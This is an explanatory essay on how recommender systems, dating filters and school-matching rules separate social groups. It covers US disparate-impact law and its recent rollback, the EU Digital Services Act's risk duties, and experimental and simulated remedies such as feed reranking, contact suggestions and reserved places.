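In the United States, an organisation can break some anti-discrimination laws without intending to. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one protected group more than others and lacks a good enough justification. HUD (2023) applied this to housing in a rule that covers unjustified discriminatory effects "regardless of whether there was an intent to discriminate". The rule sets out a test in three steps:

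1. The person who sues must show that a practice actually or predictably harms a protected group more than others, or that it creates or reinforces segregated housing.
2. The defendant can answer that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate purpose.
3. The person who sues can still win by showing that another practice would serve that purpose with a less discriminatory effect.

None of the three claims about intention is a defence under this test. A property website that predictably reinforced segregation would have to justify its ranking, even if nobody there had intended or noticed the result. Ebadolahi argues that using a protected trait, or a proxy for it, to steer housing or job ads can even count as intentional discrimination, whatever the advertisers wanted.

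The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, with safeguards described in a briefing by the law firm Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). The person who sues has to identify a policy that caused the uneven outcome, not just show that the outcome is uneven. In a case about a recommender, this could be the hardest part, because the company can answer that its users' choices caused the separation. Only a comparison with some alternative would show how much the software added to it.

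Since 2025, the federal government has been abandoning the doctrine. An executive order in April of that year told agencies to stop relying on it, and the changes since then include these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money |
| January 2026 | HUD proposes to delete its three-step test |
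| June 2026 | The Transportation Department announces that it is rescinding its own provisions |
| July 2026 | The Education Department does the same, with immediate effect |
| August 2026 | HUD proposes to change its rules for recipients of federal money as well |

The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact regulation in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department rescinded its own in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Suppose a district's school-matching system gives priority to children who live near a school, and this leaves classrooms more separated than families' own rankings of schools would have. The Education Department will now treat that policy as discriminatory only if the district intended to discriminate.

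In its August notice, HUD (2026) defends the change by arguing that the law on recipients of federal money prohibits only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court said in 2001. It also argues that organisations which fear liability for unequal outcomes will start treating people differently by race to even out those outcomes, which the Constitution generally forbids. Sixty civil rights and education groups replied to the Education Department that discrimination isn't always explicit and that courts have recognised the standard for decades.

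Housing law has changed less than this list might suggest. The January proposal by HUD (2026) was not final in August. It would remove HUD's own test, but as the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out, HUD doesn't say that disparate-impact claims are invalid. The proposal would leave them to the courts, where the 2015 ruling still applies. States can also act under their own laws. NFHA (2026), a campaign group for fair housing, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. An American platform that separates people unintentionally is therefore less likely to face action from federal agencies than it was in 2022, but it can still be sued.

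### Duties to look for risks in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, without waiting for a lawsuit. They must consider risks from both the design and the use of their services, including how their recommender systems contribute. These risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, and on civic discourse and elections. Platforms must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find, such as adapting their algorithms. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they fail to comply.

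This makes it hard for a large platform to claim it didn't know, because finding out is part of its duty. But the act doesn't list separation as a risk. A regulator would have to show that separation harms something on the list, and a platform whose users had sorted themselves into like-minded groups could argue that the sorting hadn't harmed civic discourse.

Enforcement has only recently reached recommenders. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X to how the company manages risks from its recommender system. The following month, it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations. That case is about compulsive use, which a platform could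 fix without mixing its users any more than it does now.

### Who answers for the sum of everyone's choices

The case for holding the software's owner responsible is that the owner can see the combined effect of users' choices and change it. A user who leaves a group can't see what thousands of other departures add up to, and couldn't change the total by staying. Once the owner has measured an effect and knows of a workable alternative, keeping the software as it is becomes a decision, and it matters little that nobody wanted the effect for its own sake.

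The opposing case is that a platform shouldn't have to answer for the company its users choose. Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's policy chief, reportedly called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic", and Zuckerberg said in a speech that "You can't impose tolerance top-down." Even the Common Ground team decided that Facebook shouldn't stop people from forming communities. An owner who wants to mix people must also decide whether to mix them by race, politics, age or something else, and usually has to collect that trait or guess it, as Meta does from surnames and postcodes. Some separation online also comes from life offline, which the platform doesn't control.

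Facebook's executives didn't apply this second view consistently. When engineers reduced the spread of clickbait headlines, conservative content lost more reach than liberal content because the far right had more clickbait accounts and publishers in the United States. The engineers hadn't intended this, but Kaplan and others treated it as a reason for caution. They were holding the company responsible for a foreseeable but unintended difference between groups. Critics of its recommendations were asking for the same kind of responsibility.

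The strength of either position depends on how much the users chose for themselves. It is hard to blame users for the job ads, since the software picked the audience before anyone could respond. A forum that people find, join and leave on their own is closer to Schelling's board, and its owner has a better excuse. Recommended groups fall in between, because users decide whether to join but the platform picks which groups to show them. In such cases it seems fair to hold the owner responsible only for amplification, meaning the separation the software adds compared with an alternative the owner could have used. Facebook's 64% is an upper limit on the share of joins that its tools added, and finding the true share would have required an experiment that withheld the recommendations from some users.

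## Choosing a way to reduce separation

An owner who has measured how much separation the software adds still has to decide what to change. Separation can arise at several steps, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another:

| Step | Possible remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much difference people tolerate | Encourage friendlier attitudes or norms | It takes time and can seem paternalistic | Attitudes change too little to affect who leaves |
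| What people see | Show more posts from the other side, or fewer hostile ones | Users may enjoy the feed less | Unwelcome posts drive people out |
| Where people are sent | Suggest different contacts, groups or partners | Fewer suggestions lead to a lasting tie | Users ignore the suggestions or compensate for them |
| How places are allotted | Random allocation, reserved places or quotas | Some people don't get the place they wanted | People leave the system altogether |

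### Making people more tolerant

The most direct remedy in Schelling's model would be to lower people's thresholds, and contact between groups may help. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes experiments on affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own political side and the other. The gap shrank after people interacted in mixed groups and grew after they did so in like-minded ones.

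A small gain in tolerance may not affect separation, however. In Törnberg's model of communities, with ten contacts, lowering θ from 0.19 to 0.11 changes nothing, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.09 cuts departures from an evenly split community by about 90%. In the ring model of Barmpalias and colleagues, more tolerance can even increase separation, since clusters are much larger at thresholds slightly below one-half than at one-half.

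### Showing people more of the other side

Törnberg's model predicts that a filter can keep a community mixed by guaranteeing people some like-minded company. It also predicts that showing people more users who disagree with them will cause people to leave, although such exposure seems sensible if contact makes people more tolerant.

Showing people more varied views could reduce divisions or deepen them, depending on how people react. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) simulates people whose opinions move towards some of the views they encounter and away from others. In the simulations, more varied exposure reduces divisions when people mostly move towards what they see, but can deepen them when enough people move away. Experiments have found both kinds of reaction. In a 2018 experiment described in *Opinion dynamics*, conservatives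 became more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side. Other experiments found that opposing views reduced hostility.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea on 23,377 American Facebook users. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of half of them:

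| Source of the posts people saw | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no measurable effect on hostility towards the other party or on seven other political attitudes. Participants also spent about as much time on Facebook as before.

This is weaker evidence against Törnberg's prediction than it seems. Sources that leaned neither way filled more than half of the space that like-minded posts lost. Participants still saw about 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the usual feed, so few of them can have felt alone in their views. The study also measured total time on Facebook, and people can leave a group or drop a friend without using the site any less.

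Participants partly compensated for the change by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to posts from the other side. A ranking program trained on these reactions could start showing more like-minded posts again.

Changing the tone of posts may do more to improve people's feelings than changing which political side the posts come from. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter American users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This is a small change, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth. Part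 of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

Two of the alternatives individually had statistically significant effects. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. A version of the first that promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones had no clear effect, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

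Participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the added news and with posts chosen to challenge political stereotypes.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a shorter experiment on X that moved hostile political posts up or down the feed. According to Stray and colleagues, this reranking changed the gap by 2.1 degrees. By contrast, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* compared slanted with balanced YouTube recommendations in three experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage, and found little effect.

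Less hostility doesn't necessarily mean less separation. Stray and colleagues report how participants felt, but not whether they followed more people from the other side or stayed longer in mixed communities. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm changed whom people followed but not how hostile they were. A platform that wants to reduce separation has to measure it directly.

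The length of a test also matters. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of months. A company that tried such a feed for a single month could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its average effect on engagement.

### Changing whom people are connected to

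A platform can also try to create ties between groups. Blex and Yasseri (2020) argue in *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks* that this can't work in the long run, however many ties the software redirects to people who are different.

Their network is infinitely large and has two groups. Everyone starts with one random tie and adds another at each step. If a share *x* of a person's ties are to the other group, the probability that the next tie is to their own group is

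*p* = *f*(*x*).

Blex and Yasseri assume that *f* rises with *x* at a decreasing rate and that *f*(1) = 1. Someone who knows only people from the other group is therefore certain to choose someone similar next. Ties can also break, but old ones rarely do. Blex and Yasseri conclude that *p* approaches 1 given unlimited time, and ties between the groups disappear.

The proof doesn't establish this. It shows that each new tie has less and less influence on later choices, which is true of any growing average, then concludes that *p* must approach 1. But if ties to the other group disappeared, *x* would be 0 and *p* would be *f*(0), which is less than 1 because *f* keeps rising until it reaches 1 at *x* = 1. People would therefore begin to choose the other group again.

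The function *f*(*x*) = √*x* meets all the assumptions. If all ties last equally long, the network settles where *x* = 1 − √*x*, with 38% of ties between the groups. Even if ties between groups last only half as long as others, they still make up about 30%. The assumed preference weakens as people get more similar contacts, so it counteracts separation instead of amplifying it. Complete separation would require assuming that people always choose their own group, whatever contacts they already have, which would build the conclusion into the model.

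The argument about software has a similar problem. In the most extreme case, the software turns every tie within a group into a tie between groups. All ties would then be between groups, but Blex and Yasseri conclude that none would be. They get this result by using *f*(1) where their equations give *f*(*q*), with *q* as the share of new ties that go to the other group. For weaker interventions, their formula gives a negative number of ties, which suggests that it is wrong.

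Their model illustrates how users can undo part of a remedy. Suppose software redirects a fifth of the ties that people would otherwise form within their own group. With *f*(*x*) = √*x* and ties that last equally long, the share of ties between groups rises from 38% to 46%. It would rise to 51% if people didn't respond, but having more contacts outside their group makes them choose people within it more often. The Facebook users in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues also partly compensated.

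Separation also depends on the method a platform uses to suggest contacts. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares several methods in simulated networks. When both groups already favoured their own members, two of the methods kept increasing the share of ties within groups. With the others, the effect depended on which group favoured its own members more at the start. A method that reduces separation in one network may therefore fail to do so in another.

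The timing of recommendations could also matter. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), recommendations that began at step 10 strengthened people's tendency to connect with similar users. By step 25, people had formed ties between clusters on their own, and recommendations introduced then helped preserve those ties. A platform could test this by waiting before it suggests contacts to new users. It could also try to keep users from cutting ties, for example by letting them mute someone for a while, an idea that Blex and Yasseri attribute to Sasahara and colleagues.

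### Removing filters from a dating platform

On a dating platform, users' own search settings can keep groups apart. In *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) simulated what happens when a platform changes those settings. The simulated platform starts with 300 users of two races and gains four more each day for over five years. Users filter profiles by whichever trait matters most to them, exchange messages, and may eventually meet. They leave when they find a long-term partner or after too many failed searches or relationships.

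Removing the race filter, while keeping the others, raised the interracial share of long-term relationships from 10.5% to 18.3%. But it reduced the total number of relationships by almost 20%, because users found it harder to find someone they wanted. For every 100 relationships with the filter, there would be about 80 without it. Around 15 of these would be interracial, up from 10 or 11, while about 24 same-race relationships would be lost. Roughly half of the rise in the interracial share comes from the loss of same-race relationships.

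A milder change was to let users filter by race but also show them people who hadn't stated theirs. This raised the interracial share by only 3.4 percentage points, but fewer users gave up after fruitless searches. Giving users more traits to filter by added two to three points. Encouraging users to disregard race, for instance through pledges, added about four points on its own and less than three once the race filter was gone. The effect was limited partly because users' preferences shifted back when they encountered less favourable norms while dating offline.

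Removing the race filter also had less effect when race was strongly correlated with other traits. A user who can't filter by race may filter by music or politics and still see mostly people of one race. The simulation leaves out matching algorithms, which could learn the same correlations from users' choices. Its percentages depend on many assumptions about how people date, so they are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting results on an actual platform.

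### Allotting places

Whoever allocates scarce places can mix people without changing their preferences. In *A Schelling model with switching agents*, Hazan and Randon-Furling (2013) simulated a city in which a landlord, such as a housing association, lets some homes without regard to group. Everyone else has four neighbouring squares and is content only if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are from a different group. The score below is twice the average share of neighbours from a different group, so it is 1 for a random mixture and 0 for complete separation.

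| Homes let without regard to group | Final score |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 0 |
| 20%, whose tenants never change | About 0.2 |
| 20%, whose tenants change over time | About 0.35 |

The policy worked equally well when it began halfway through, after the city had already separated. But it may have mixed only the landlord's tenants and their immediate neighbours. If 20% of homes have random tenants, 36% of neighbouring pairs include at least one such home (1 − 0.8²), and half of those pairs will be mixed. The score would then be 0.36 even if all other residents lived entirely apart. The tenants also can't move away, whereas people whom a platform places in a group at random can leave it.

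Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018), in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, changed how a few people move. Their model city has only one kind of resident, and everyone likes a block best when it is half full. Most people move if it makes them more satisfied, but altruists move only if it raises the city's total satisfaction. Without altruists, people crowd into blocks that are about 71% full and leave others empty, and average satisfaction is 0.59 out of 1.

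Altruists leave the crowded blocks and gather in an emptier one. Once enough of them are there, the block attracts people from the crowded ones. When it becomes more than half full, the altruists move on and make another block attractive. According to the formulas, everyone's satisfaction reaches 1 once the number of altruists reaches half the capacity of one block, however large the city is. With 36 blocks of 225 places each, that means about 113 altruists among 3,240 residents. Fewer than about 65 would have no effect.

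A platform might imitate this by asking volunteers to build up mixed groups and move on once others have joined. But the model doesn't divide people into separate groups, so it shows how a few people can relieve crowding but doesn't address how to mix a population. The altruists also need to know how each move affects everyone, and the result depends on the layout of the city. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020) found in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks* that when the blocks form a star, self-interested people can reach the best outcome without altruists, and adding altruists lowers average satisfaction.

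Schools can control their mix more directly. Under controlled choice, families rank schools, but the matching program keeps each school's intake within set limits for each group. In the earlier example, two schools have 100 places each, and 60 blue and 40 green pupils rank North first while the others rank South first. If each school reserves half its places for each group but lets anyone take the unfilled ones, nothing changes, because only 40 green pupils rank North first. A strict limit of 50 per group produces an even split, but 20 of the 200 pupils lose their first choice.

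Reserved places work better when a school is oversubscribed. If 80 blue and 60 green pupils want North, and the blue pupils have priority because they live nearby, North admits 80 blue and 20 green pupils. Reserving half the places for each group makes the split 50:50. Forty pupils miss out either way, so the reservation changes who gets in without reducing the number who get their first choice.

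A strict limit denies more pupils their first choice if the schools have already separated. In the earlier example where families react to the previous year's intake, with *b* = 2, the split eventually reaches 87:13. If the city then introduces a limit of 50 per group, about 74 of the 200 pupils lose their first choice. The next year, families see two evenly mixed schools, and the number who lose their first choice falls to 20. But if all 74 pupils went to private schools instead of the other school, North would be left with 50 blue and 13 green pupils, a split of 79:21.

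Limits also can't remove separation that arises before families choose. In Amsterdam, 42% of the separation in secondary schools came from ability tracks, and limits within each track would not reduce that part. Where the law forbids assigning pupils by race, a city could use income or neighbourhood instead, but this would mix pupils by race only to the extent that income or neighbourhood is correlated with race.

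### Testing a remedy

An owner can narrow down the options in four steps:

1. **Find the step that produces the separation.** If a community's newcomers are already one-sided, the cause probably lies in suggestions or existing ties. If the newcomers are mixed but one group leaves sooner, look at what its members see and how others treat them. If families' lists would produce more mixed schools than the final assignment does, look at the priority rules.
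2. **Change the software for whole communities chosen at random.** A test on scattered users would miss a cascade.
3. **Let the system retrain during the test.** In the restaurant simulation by Weng and colleagues, retraining caused about three-quarters of the added segregation under the most accurate algorithm. Promoting less popular restaurants there also did more to spread visits than to mix people, so the test has to measure separation itself.
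4. **Count departures as well as exposure, separately for each group.** Include people who stop posting but keep reading. Suppose half of a platform's users get 10% of their posts from the other side and half get 30%, an average of 20%. If half of the first group leaves, the average rises to 23%, although nobody's feed has become more mixed.
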